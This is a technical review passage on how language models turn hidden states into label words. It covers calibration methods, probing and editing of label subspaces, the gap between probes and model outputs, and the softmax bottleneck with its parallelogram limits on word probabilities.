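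Cho, Sakai and colleagues tested six models, from the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT2-XL to Llama 2 34B, on ten datasets with 16 labelled texts per class. Hidden Calibration scored about 20% higher than the best competing method on average, and at best it roughly doubled the uncorrected score. The gap was even wider on TREC. With four examples in the prompt, the macro-F1 scores were:

| Method | What it compares | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 13B |
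|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Label words | 16.8 | 23.2 |
| Batch calibration | Label words | 20.3 | 22.9 |
| Nearest centroid | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary | 46.1 | 56.8 |
| Hidden Calibration | Hidden state | 71.6 | 75.6 |

Hidden Calibration did not give the best score in every test. On a hate-speech dataset where 87% of the texts belonged to one class, it lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 24.0 to 20.7. On film reviews, with no examples in the prompt, GPT2-XL scored 59.8 with Hidden Calibration and 67.0 with batch calibration.

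Hidden Calibration also has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from the labels of the calibration texts. The only other method in the table that does so is the centroid method on the whole vocabulary. Batch calibration received the same texts but does not use their labels. Hidden Calibration is in effect a simple probe. Its success shows that the last hidden state often contains class information that the label words do not capture, but it does not show that the model would have used that information.

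The full set of word probabilities also contains this information. If the differences between unembedding vectors span all d dimensions, one can reconstruct h exactly from the logarithms of those probabilities. The centroid method in the third row probably does worse because distances between probability vectors depend mostly on a few very likely words. Keeping only the label words does lose information, since it reduces thousands of numbers to one in a two-class task.

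Cho, Kato and colleagues found that the hidden state contains the information needed for classification well before the last layer. In Llama 3 70B, accuracy using the label words rose from 49.3% at layer 34 to 66.2% at the last layer, while accuracy using class centroids went from 84.3% to 83.2%. The later layers improved only the label-word predictions, as one would expect if those layers mainly align the hidden state with the label words.

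However, the two lines of research conflict on the effect of adding examples. Cho, Sakai and colleagues measured how much the scores of different classes overlapped in OPT-2.7B, an older open model from Meta. As they added examples, the overlap shrank for scores based on centroids but stayed high for scores based on label words. That looks like better separability with no better alignment, the reverse of what happened in Llama2-70B. The conflict may come from the difference in models. It may also come from the difference in measurements, since a trained classifier can already score well on classes whose centroids are close together, which leaves it little room to improve when the examples push them apart. Nobody seems to have run both measurements on the same model.

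Centroids do not transfer well between datasets, even when the label words are the same. In OPT-2.7B, using centroids from the same dataset improved the uncorrected score by 37 to 39 points on restaurant reviews, laptop reviews and financial news. Swapping centroids between restaurant and laptop reviews still improved it by 21 to 29 points. Every swap that involved financial news or tweets gained less than 10 points, and three of them lowered the score. The direction that separates "positive" from "negative" texts therefore varies by dataset, but u_positive − u_negative is fixed. No fixed pair of label words could align well with every dataset's direction unless the model adjusts its states to the task.

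### An answer first and a word later

Alignment grows in later layers, which suggests that a model computes the answer before expressing it as a label word. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) tested this in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* by copying hidden states between prompts. They call computing the answer "inference" and expressing it in the prompt's label words "verbalization".

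Suppose two prompts ask whether one sentence follows from another. The source prompt labels its examples "true" and "false", and the receiving prompt uses "cat" and "dog" in their place. The prompts end with different sentence pairs, chosen so that the source run answers "true" and the receiving run answers "dog". The experimenters copy the state at the answer position from the source run into the same layer of the receiving run. If the copied state holds an answer that is not yet tied to a label word, the output should be "cat", which neither run would have produced alone.

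In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, the result depended on where the experimenters made the copy:

- At layers 1 to 17, the output mostly stayed "dog", so the state did not yet carry a usable answer.
- At layers 18 to 20, the output changed to "cat" in at least 70% of cases for nearly every set of label words.
- From layer 21, the output increasingly became "true", so the state already carried the source prompt's own word.

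The label pairs included "foo" and "bar", "black" and "white", and "good" and "bad". The same pattern appeared in three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and on film reviews and news topics. Tao and colleagues mostly left out cases where accuracy was below 70%, so the results describe what happens when a model uses the new labels successfully and provide little evidence about why it sometimes fails.

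Another possible explanation is that the copied state contains only the source's sentences, and the later layers of the receiving run solve the task from scratch. To test this, Tao and colleagues gave the two prompts different tasks with the same labels. For example, the source task might be to label sentence pairs by whether they came from government files or fiction, while the receiving task was still to judge whether one sentence followed from the other. If the later layers were solving the task from scratch, the output would follow the receiving prompt's task. In every setting but one, the output matched the source's task more than half of the time, at layers before the source's own words took over, so the copied state already held a task-specific answer. The rates varied a good deal between tasks, and the experimenters treat this test as supporting evidence only.

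Swapping states in this way does not show how verbalization works, but the retrieval step is an obvious candidate explanation. A copied state that represents "this follows" would match the examples labelled "cat" in the receiving prompt, and induction heads would then copy "cat" to the answer position. On this reading, the two accounts describe the same process at different levels of detail, with encoding producing the answer and retrieval finding the word for it.

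### Arbitrary labels

Arbitrary labels are a harder test of these accounts, because the model has to replace a word it would naturally use. Yang and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with the symbols "#" and "@" in Llama2-70B. "Positive" and "negative" still appeared among the states' main directions at layers 25 and 26, and "@" first appeared around layer 41. On a task with the labels "true", "maybe" and "false", the word "False" appeared at layer 24 and the symbols at layer 45. The ordinary words kept competing with the symbols up to the last layers. The states' alignment with the symbols rose less than their alignment with normal labels did, and accuracy was lower.

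Tao and colleagues saw something similar with news topics. When they copied a hidden state into a prompt with arbitrary labels, the output was sometimes a related word, such as "science" or "politics", that was not a label in either prompt. The intermediate answer therefore leans towards words with the right meaning, and verbalization has to overcome that preference when the labels are arbitrary. This would explain why meaningful labels usually work better than abstract ones. It also means that a model can misclassify a text when the labels are "foo" and "bar" even though its intermediate answer was right.

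The accounts differ in how much they depend on the examples' label positions. With "positive" and "negative", a model can use the encoded review directly, since it has learned in training which word goes with praise. This probably explains much of why blocking the merge reduced accuracy so little in Llama 3 8B, where all six tasks had meaningful labels. With "foo" and "bar", the model can learn the pairing only from the prompt. If it stores that pairing by merging, blocking the merge should bring accuracy close to chance. That experiment would test the merging step much better than the existing one, especially if it also blocked attention from the label words to the reviews.

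A task vector represents a task, such as "name the capital", in a model's hidden state. Earlier work computed one by averaging hidden states over a dataset, and inserting this average into a run with uninformative examples could work almost as well as using real examples. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) find that no such global vector exists for some tasks, particularly categorization tasks whose rule can be inferred only by comparing several examples. Instead, information from each example first moves to the position of its answer, the label word, and forms a local task vector there. In some tasks the local vectors converge into a global one in later layers, but in categorization tasks they do not.

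The first part agrees well with the merging step, since both place information about each example at its label word. The second part seems to conflict with a result from Yang and colleagues. They averaged the outputs of induction heads over 50 prompts and inserted the sum of these averages at layer 30 of Llama2-70B. This single vector substantially improved classification when the prompt contained no examples.

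The two findings are compatible if the tasks differ in what the model already knows. A vector that is the same for every review would only act as calibration does if it were added to the last hidden state. If it is added at layer 30, it can change how the later layers process the state, for example so that they move an existing difference between favourable and unfavourable reviews onto u_positive − u_negative. That is enough for sentiment, which the model can recognize without examples. If the prompt invents a new category, the state may contain no such difference, and the model has to compare each new item with the individual examples.

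## Whether one hidden state holds separate subspaces for different labels

A model that recognizes a review's sentiment without examples may also recognize its language and the kind of product, so its hidden state may separate reviews in several ways at once. Coexistence here means that one hidden state holds the answers to two questions and the model can use each answer separately. To demonstrate this convincingly, researchers must first use probes to read both labels from the same state, meaning the same text, token position and layer. They must also measure the angle between the two label subspaces and compare it with the angle expected by chance. Finally, they must show that editing the state can change the model's answer to one question but not the other.

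Reading both labels is the easiest part and shows the least, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. The angle needs a measure that works for subspaces as well as single directions. If a_1 to a_r are unit vectors at right angles that span one subspace, and b_1 to b_r do the same for the other, a common choice is

overlap = (1/r) Σ_i Σ_j (a_i · b_j)²

This overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional state have an average overlap of r/d, which is about 0.05 for 200-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional state. Nearly perpendicular subspaces are therefore expected by chance in a large space, and are weak evidence that training keeps two labels apart. A smaller angle also doesn't rule out controlling the labels separately. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the reading directions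 for sentiment and French were only 45 degrees apart, yet adding (0, 1) changed French alone.

A selective edit is the strongest evidence, but only before the last layer. At the last layer, algebra guarantees it. Let a and c be the differences between the unembedding vectors of two pairs of label words. If a and c are not parallel, adding

e = a − (a · c / c · c) c

to the final hidden state raises the separation of one pair and leaves the other unchanged, because e · c = 0. This works even if the state contains no information about either question. At an earlier layer, the rest of the network has to process the edited state, so the result depends on how the model uses it.

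### Finding subspaces without labels

Most methods start from a label and look for its direction. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) instead divides the whole space into subspaces without using labels. As in the earlier toy models, features that exclude one another, such as "the" and "under" as the previous token, can share dimensions, while features that occur together, such as the previous token and the topic, should be at right angles.

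They tested this in a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues, with 40 features in two groups of 20 and a hidden state of 12 numbers. At most one feature per group was active at a time. After training, each group's feature directions overlapped within a five-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces were at right angles. The subspaces were less close to perpendicular when each group was inactive 75% of the time, so that features from both groups were rarely active together.

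Neighbor distance minimization rotates the hidden states and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. If a block contains a single group of mutually exclusive features, the states' projections onto it lie along a few lines, and each projection has close neighbours. If a block mixes two groups, the projections spread out over all the combinations of their features, so neighbours are farther apart. The method therefore looks for the rotation that brings nearest neighbours within each block as close together as possible. It merges two blocks if they share too much information.

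In GPT-2 small, the method found separate blocks in a single hidden state at the word "a" that held the current word, the previous word ("under"), the position in the text and the topic (licences and permissions). To test whether the model uses such blocks, Huang and Hahn replaced one block at a time with its value from a run on a different input. They did this for five pieces of information that earlier work had traced through the model, such as the previous token, and measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if every block has the same effect and close to 1 if one block accounts for nearly all of the effect. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative method and 0.21 for a random rotation. Huang and Hahn treat values above 0.6 as satisfactory. One of the five, the name of a sentence's subject, reached only 0.50 before adjustment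 for the size of the blocks.

A further experiment tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts with two competing answers. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later breaks off at "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics", and it copied about 60% of the time on such prompts. The experimenters replaced blocks of the hidden state with the corresponding blocks from two other kinds of run. In the first, an invented name replaced both mentions of Planck, so the model had nothing to recall. In the second, the invented name replaced only the first mention, so the model had no matching name to copy from. Replacing one block of 256 dimensions made the model copy every time when the new block came from the first kind of run, and had no effect when it came from the second. Replacing a block of 64 dimensions affected only copying. Gemma-2-2B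 gave similar results. Other ways of dividing the space usually produced blocks whose effects on copying and recall rose and fell together.

This is good evidence that recalled and copied answers depend on different parts of the space. It doesn't show that both answers are in one hidden state, because the experimenters replaced each block at every token position, so one block might matter at Planck's name and the other at the end of the prompt. The right angles between blocks aren't evidence either, because a rotation produces them by construction. "Literature" and "Physics" also answer the same question, so raising the probability of one tends to lower that of the other, whereas coexistence concerns answers that need not compete.

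### Subspaces for places, people and organisms

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* compares subspaces across five domains: locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. For each level of each hierarchy, the experimenters estimated a linear map from an item's hidden state to that of its parent category, such as from "Osaka" to "Japan". When they varied the number of dimensions the map could use, scores peaked at about 150 to 250, in models whose states have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. A simplex for k classes takes k − 1 dimensions, so a favourable-or-unfavourable label needs only one. These hierarchies have many more classes, including 263 countries in the location data.

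The overlap between subspaces, measured with the formula above, was consistently lower across domains than within them. To move an item to a different parent, the experimenters subtracted the old parent's vector from the item's hidden state at every layer and added the new parent's. In Llama 3.1 8B, this intervention worked in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. The experimenters could often use maps from one domain to identify parents in another, but interventions based on those maps worked much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains.

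These results show that the model stores hierarchies for different kinds of item in partly different places. But the states come from different items, such as "Osaka" for locations and "Shohei Ohtani" for people, so no single state had to hold labels from two domains. Ohtani would make a better test, since he is both a baseball player and Japanese. An experimenter could read his profession and country from the same state, change the profession, and check whether the model still connects him with Japan.

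### When a probe does better than the model's own words

Other studies compare the label a probe predicts from the hidden state with the model's output. If the probe is right where the model is wrong, the right answer might lie in a subspace that doesn't affect the scores the model gives the label words.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) labelled requests to an AI assistant by whether each needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something, as booking a flight does. They trained linear probes to predict these labels from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They also asked the model to give the three labels in words, after showing it definitions and four examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right for 94.0% of 920 requests, compared with 68.0% for the model's written answers.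 Only the probes were right on 29.6% of requests, and only the written answers were right on 3.6%. In three other models, the gap was 25 to 38 percentage points.

The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the model had only four. Most of Llama's gap comes from the question about outside information, where the labels depend on what information a model can be expected to have already. This is partly a matter of convention, which 1,600 examples probably convey better than four. The gap was only 1.2 points on the question of whether a request changes something, for which the prompt gave a simple rule about verbs.

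Three classifiers trained on the same 1,600 labels, but using only the text of the requests, scored between 83.3% and 86.0%. Without access to any hidden state, the best of them accounts for 18 of the 26 points by which Llama's probes outscored its own answers. But the probes capture something more, since they scored 60.5% on 220 requests with misleading wording, while the text classifiers scored 36% to 39%. One of these requests gave the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock" and then asked for that number. This result shows that the hidden states contain more than simple text features, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to say what they contain.

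The study comes close to reading three labels from one state, but the best probes came from different layers (14, 7 and 16). The cosine similarities between these probes were 0.016, −0.009 and −0.030, about what random directions would give, but comparing probes across layers doesn't measure an angle within any one state. Choo and colleagues did not edit the states, and they acknowledge that the models might express the same labels under other prompts or training.

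In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) compared two directions at the same layer. They gave seven models 313 solvable math problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lacked essential information or contained a contradiction. A "knowledge" probe predicted whether a problem was solvable, and a "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model's written reasoning treated it as solvable, as judged by another language model. Both probes did better than chance in every model. The cosine similarity between their directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, which corresponds to angles of about 75 to 50 degrees.

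These directions are far from perpendicular, so adding a vector along one also changes the reading along the other. Part of the angle between them may be noise. Two probes trained on different samples to detect the same property would not match exactly, and less accurate probes would match less closely. The two lowest cosines came from the two models with the least accurate knowledge probes. Training two knowledge probes on separate halves of the problems would show how high a cosine to expect when the property is the same.

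Changing the prompt gives better evidence that the two can vary separately. When the experimenters hinted that a problem might be unsolvable, the verbalization probe alone changed its prediction in 19% to 55% of cases, depending on the model and the hint, while the knowledge probe alone changed in 7% to 18%. The gap was clear for every combination of model and hint except Llama-3.1-8B with the weaker hint. However, the states came from tokens throughout the written reasoning, so the verbalization probe may partly read a verdict the model has already written. Xiros and colleagues report that steering along the probe directions helped models decline unsolvable problems, but they did not test whether the answer to a second question stayed the same.

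In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report even larger gaps. They placed each candidate answer after its question, took the hidden state at the last token, and averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers over 50 questions. Choosing the candidate furthest along the direction of this average difference raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of ARC science questions, from 48% to 80%. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 29% to 80%.

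The baseline is weak because it scores each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens without showing the model the other options, so right answers can lose probability to synonyms that are not among the options. Listing the options with letters and having the model choose one would be a fairer comparison. The direction might also reflect how true answers in TruthfulQA are worded. Scoring the answers without their questions could check this.

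Armstrong and colleagues found low cosine similarities, at most 0.31, between directions for different benchmarks, and take this as evidence that different kinds of correctness have separate subspaces. In support of this, the ARC direction improved TruthfulQA scores in three smaller models by only 5 to 13 points, while TruthfulQA's own direction improved them by 38 to 45. But each direction comes from a different set of questions, so this evidence has the same limitation as the comparison of places with people.

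### How much of the gap is label-word bias

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested the alternative explanations more thoroughly. They gave models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single change in meaning, usually an added or removed negation. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a linear probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.964, meaning it scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 96.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

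The separation between "YES" and "NO" was nearly as informative, with an AUC of 0.887. It was positive for every conclusion, and its mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so this was an extreme case of label-word bias. Fitting one threshold raised accuracy to 81.0%, and subtracting the median separation did equally well. Calibration with placeholders reached only 55.9%. In larger versions of the model, the probe had even less to add:

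| Qwen3 model | AUC of the separation | AUC of the probe | Accuracy choosing "YES" or "NO" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 50.0% |
| 4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.3% |
| 8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.3% |

Most of what the probe found therefore already lay along u_YES − u_NO. The smallest model's hidden state contained more information about the answer than its output showed, but a misplaced threshold explains this gap without a separate subspace.

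Four worked examples had almost the same effect as the threshold. They moved the mean separation from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the AUC hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893). In Llama2-70B, by contrast, examples mainly aligned the states with the label words. There may have been less misalignment to correct here because "YES" and "NO" are natural answers to the question.

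The experimenters tested each probe on forms of proof absent from its training data and chose the layer without looking at the test items. A probe that received only the conclusion still had an AUC of 0.817, because many altered sentences sound implausible on their own. Its AUC fell to 0.592 on altered conclusions that used the same words but swapped who did what, while the full probe reached 0.915. The states therefore contained information about how the conclusion related to the premises, as well as surface cues.

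In another task, the model had to check a candidate for an ant's final position after a series of moves. Coordinates alone don't show whether they are correct, and a probe on the candidate alone scored at chance. On longer paths, neither the separation (0.54) nor the full probe (0.58) did much better than chance. On short paths, the separation reached 0.59 and the full probe 0.70, a wider gap than in the logic task. Some information can therefore lie outside the label direction when the model only partly solves a task.

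The 4B model failed differently when the answers had arbitrary labels, "A" and "B". In one condition, its separation had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Changing the threshold can't correct this, because the information lay along the label direction with its sign reversed. With ordinary labels, the probe still had a small advantage over the model, with an overall accuracy of 95.0% against 93.2%. The probe was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged, but the overall accuracies imply that it also misjudged about 30 that the model got right.

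Villuri and colleagues worked with artificial tasks and models of at most eight billion parameters, so their numbers may not carry over to requests or maths problems. One could run a similar check on Choo and colleagues' data by fitting thresholds to the model's label scores, using the 1,600 requests that trained the probes.

Surface cues matter even more when models write their own answers, because wrong answers can differ visibly from correct ones. For conclusions written by the 4B model, ten visible features such as length and format predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a hidden-state probe predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt did. The paper argues that this is to be expected, because a model's state must encode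 its own decision to refuse a question but need not represent correctness, which depends on the world.

Two other results concern what truth probes detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model has recalled knowledge, not whether its answer is true. The hidden states for one kind of false answer largely overlapped with those for true answers. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. Readings of the output could not recover the rest, which varied with architecture and training. Hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about errors that the output lacks, but much less than a comparison of probes with answers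 suggests.

### Whether coexistence needs superposition

No study here supplies all three parts of the demonstration.

| Study | Both labels read from one state | Angle between them | Edit that changes only one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Hahn | Several properties, in GPT-2 | 90 degrees, imposed by the method | For copying and recall, at all positions together |
| *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* | No, states of different items | Less overlap across domains than within | Changes one answer, with no second question |
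| Choo and colleagues | Same position, different layers | Measured only across layers | No edits |
| Xiros and colleagues | Yes | About 50 to 75 degrees | Changes one answer, with no second question |
| Armstrong and colleagues | No, states from different questions | At least 72 degrees | No edits |

There is good evidence that a probe or a similar method can read several properties from one state. The blocks for copying and recall separated cleanly, so models can probably also use two labels separately, but these studies do not demonstrate this for two label sets in one state.

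Each token position can attend only to earlier ones, so the hidden states over a review are the same whichever question follows it. This allows a direct test. An experimenter could take equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews in each of two languages, French and English, so that neither label predicts the other. After finding the subspaces for sentiment and language at one middle layer, the experimenter would replace the sentiment part of a review's states with that of a review with the opposite sentiment, then ask for the sentiment in one run and the language in another. If the subspaces are separate, only the sentiment answer should change, and replacing the language part instead should change only the language answer.

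Even clearly finding separate subspaces for different labels would not be evidence of feature superposition, because a hidden state can hold many subspaces without overlap. A five-way question takes four dimensions, so a state of 4,096 numbers has room for 1,024 such questions in orthogonal subspaces, or for 20 orthogonal subspaces of 200 dimensions, the size found for concept hierarchies. Overlap becomes unavoidable only when the subspaces together need more dimensions than the state has. The capacity bounds then limit how many features can be active at once.

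An angle below 90 degrees does not imply superposition either. The directions for knowledge and verbalization overlap even though thousands of other dimensions are available, probably because models call a problem unsolvable more often when it is. Right angles and superposition can also occur together, as in the toy network where features overlapped within each group but not between groups. Showing that a model needs superposition would require finding more independently usable features than the state has dimensions, which no experiment with two or three label sets can do.

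## How one output step spreads probability over several answers

Candidates for the next word always compete because their probabilities must add up to 1, unlike labels that answer different questions, which can share a hidden state without competing. A model still does badly in training if it gives all its probability to the most likely word.

### Why training favours states that support several words

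Suppose "With breakfast she drank a cup of" continues with "coffee" 60% of the time and "tea" 40% of the time. At each occurrence, the training penalty is −log of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ_w p(w) log q(w)

where p is the true distribution of continuations and q is the model's. A model that gives "coffee" 60% and "tea" 40% has a loss of 0.67. A 99–1 split has a loss of 1.85, because it costs 4.6 every time "tea" follows.

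No distribution does better than q = p. Since log x is never larger than x − 1,

Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0

and rearranging this gives −Σ p log q ≥ −Σ p log p. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, state the same inequality for a whole training set, where the best possible output for each context is the observed frequency of each next word.

To produce the 60–40 split, the final state h must make the logit for "coffee" higher than the logit for "tea" by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and both must be much higher than the logits for the rest of the vocabulary. If u_coffee and u_tea have length 1 and are at right angles, h = 10.41 u_coffee + 10 u_tea gives logits of 10.41 and 10. The other logits will be much lower as long as no other word's vector points in a similar direction to h. The best state for an uncertain ending therefore points partly towards each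 likely word.

Real models get close to this optimum only sometimes. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares the predictions of the Pythia models, whose training data is public, with the frequencies in that data. It measures the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was at most 0.0056 for a fifth of the sampled contexts. The best matches were mostly boilerplate with only one plausible continuation.

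The models did worse when the next word was truly uncertain, even with plenty of data. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the gap between the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions and the data had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the uncertainty of the true continuation. One such context is a line of code that declares a private text variable, cut off just before the variable's name. In the data, the next token was about as uncertain as a choice among 310 equally likely options, but the model spread probability too widely, with uncertainty equal to a choice among 1,000.

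### The softmax bottleneck

One possible reason for such errors is that the output layer can't express the right distribution. Imagine a table with a row for each context c and a column for each word w, where each entry is

log P(w | c) = u_w · h_c − log Z_c

and Z_c is the softmax denominator. The rank of a table is the smallest number of patterns from which one can build every row by scaling and adding. The inner products need at most d patterns, one for each number in the hidden state. Subtracting log Z_c shifts a whole row by the same amount, which takes one more pattern, a row of ones. The table's rank is therefore at most d + 1.

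Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. If the table of true log-probabilities has a higher rank than the limit allows, a model with this output layer must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however good its other layers are. With 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, a model can independently set the log-odds of at most 4,096 tokens relative to a reference token, and these determine the other 45,055.

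They guessed that natural language has a very high rank, since the likely next words depend on context in so many subtle ways. Their remedy, a mixture of softmaxes, computes several states for the same context and averages the resulting distributions:

P(w) = π_1 P_1(w) + π_2 P_2(w) + …

where the weights π_k add up to 1. The logarithm of a sum is not linear in the states, so the rank limit no longer applies. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the mixture lowered a recurrent network's perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.) This is indirect evidence for high rank, because a mixture might help for other reasons. Later work, cited by Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, found that the rank argument was not enough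 to explain the improvement.

### "King" or "woman", but not "queen"

The rank argument doesn't identify which sentences will cause trouble. Chang and McCallum found a kind that does, using the old word analogies. In their example, a jester wonders whether a woman or a king should get the first bow, and the sentence breaks off just before the jester's choice, so the next word should be "woman" or "king". Suppose the analogy holds exactly:

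u_king + u_woman = u_queen + u_man

Taking the inner product of both sides with h shows that the logits of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". Exponentiating and dividing by the square of the softmax denominator gives

P(king) P(woman) = P(queen) P(man)

for every possible state. If "king" and "woman" each have probability p, the other two probabilities multiply to p², and two positive numbers with that product add up to at least 2p. All four together then have at least 4p, so p can't exceed 25%.

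The lowest loss the model can reach on an even split between "king" and "woman" is therefore log 4, or 1.39, whereas an unrestricted distribution could reach log 2, or 0.69. Uneven splits are less restricted, and at nine to one the two words can together have up to 62.5% of the probability. "King" and "queen" can share all of it because they lie along one side of the parallelogram, not across its diagonal. Adding dimensions to the hidden state doesn't remove these limits if the four vectors keep the same relation.

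In real models the relation is only approximate. If the two sides of the first equation differ by a small vector ε, so that u_king + u_woman = u_queen + u_man + ε, the identity becomes

P(king) P(woman) = exp(ε · h) P(queen) P(man)

Chang and McCallum work through a case where ε · h is at most 0.2, which would raise the limit only to about 26%. For the jester sentence, they show GPT-2 giving 70% to "king", 15% to "queen", 5% to "woman" and 2% to "man". The product of the probabilities for "king" and "woman" is about 12 times the product for "queen" and "man". If that factor stayed the same, "king" and "woman" could have had 39% each, so the parallelogram alone doesn't explain why "woman" got only 5%. Chang and McCallum allow for this by noting that a model may fail to learn the best state, or that the state may be wrong for other words.

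They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sentences where either of two words from an analogy could come next, keeping the unembedding vectors fixed. For words on a diagonal, replacing the single softmax with a mixture of three lowered the validation perplexity from 2.30 to 1.75. For words on a side, the drop was smaller, from 2.11 to 1.87. In one example, the model had to complete a prompt about visits to Paris and Germany with the place the speaker preferred. With one softmax, it gave "Paris" a probability of 89%, "France" 4.5% and "Germany" 3.3%. With an extended version of the mixture, it gave "Paris" 54% and "Germany" 39%.

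The gain was larger where the theory predicts, which supports the geometric account. On ordinary web text, however, the mixture of three softmaxes improved GPT-2 Small's perplexity only from 18.72 to 18.63, so the limit seems to hurt performance little there.

### Averaging states and averaging probabilities

If one state predicts "coffee" and another predicts "tea", it is tempting to think that their average predicts each word half the time. Let the final states be h_1 and h_2, with output distributions P_1 and P_2, and mix them with weight a:

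h = a h_1 + (1 − a) h_2

Logits are linear in h, so each word's logit is the same weighted average of its two original logits. Exponentiating turns that sum into a product:

P(w) ∝ P_1(w)^a P_2(w)^(1−a)

After division by the total, this is a normalized geometric mixture. Backour (2026) derives this result for mixtures of two candidates in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*. Averaging the probabilities would instead give the arithmetic mixture a P_1(w) + (1 − a) P_2(w). Yang, Dai and colleagues had averaged states before the softmax as a baseline, because doing so leaves the rank limit in place.

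Suppose the first state gives "coffee" 99% and "tea" 1%, and the second gives the reverse. The logit of "coffee" minus the logit of "tea" is then +4.6 for the first state and −4.6 for the second. Mixing the states with weights of 70% and 30% gives a difference of 0.4 × 4.6, or 1.84, so "coffee" gets 86%. Averaging the probabilities with the same weights would give it 69.6%. The size of this exaggeration depends on how strongly the two states disagree. If they gave "coffee" 60% and 40%, both methods would give 54%.

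A third word can gain even more. Here both states have equal weight:

| Word | First state | Second state | Average of the probabilities | Output of the averaged state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 34% |
| tea | 1% | 90% | 45.5% | 34% |
| milk | 9% | 9% | 9% | 32% |

"Milk" has a modest but not negligible probability in both states. The geometric mixture sharply lowers the probability of any word that is unlikely in either state, so "milk" ends up with nearly the same probability as the other two candidates. "Queen" and "man" gain probability in much the same way when a state lies between "king" and "woman".

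These calculations apply to states after the final rescaling. Averaging the states before it can give an even sharper result. When two equally long states at right angles are mixed 70–30, their average is 76% as long as either. Restoring the original length raises the separation from 1.84 to 2.41 and gives "coffee" a probability of 92%.

A model can still produce a 70–30 split. In the two-word example, mixing the states with weights of 59% and 41% would produce it, and a network can also compute a suitable state without averaging. But the weights in a mixture of states are not the output probabilities, and feeding the output back into the model can compound the difference.

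### What follows for label words

Near-synonyms are the simplest case. After training, similar words have similar unembedding vectors, as *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) notes, and these vectors are the same in every context. The log-odds of "good" over "great" are (u_good − u_great) · h. If the difference between the vectors has length 0.05 and hidden states have length 20, the log-odds stay between −1 and 1, so neither word can be more than about 2.7 times as probable as the other. "Good" then gets at most 73%, even when the hidden state clearly encodes a favourable review. A label word can lose probability to its synonyms in this way. "Good" and "great" are also poor labels for four-star and five-star reviews, because only a large change in the hidden state would separate them clearly.

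Related labels cause trouble when a text fits two of them. Suppose someone tags stories by their characters, using "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" as label words, and accepts every label with a probability above 30%. If the four vectors form a parallelogram, no hidden state can give both "king" and "woman" a probability above 30%, even for a story about a king and a woman. Calibrating by subtracting a constant from each label's score doesn't solve this. It could favour "king" and "woman" over the other two, but it would do so by the same factor for every story. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each character avoids the problem, because each answer then has its own output step.

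These limits hardly matter for a choice between two labels. If only "king" and "woman" are compared, their relative probabilities can take any value as long as their vectors differ. Four label words can take any relative probabilities only if their vectors form a tetrahedron. Four words whose vectors form a parallelogram cannot, because a parallelogram lies in a single plane.

### How much the limits matter in large models

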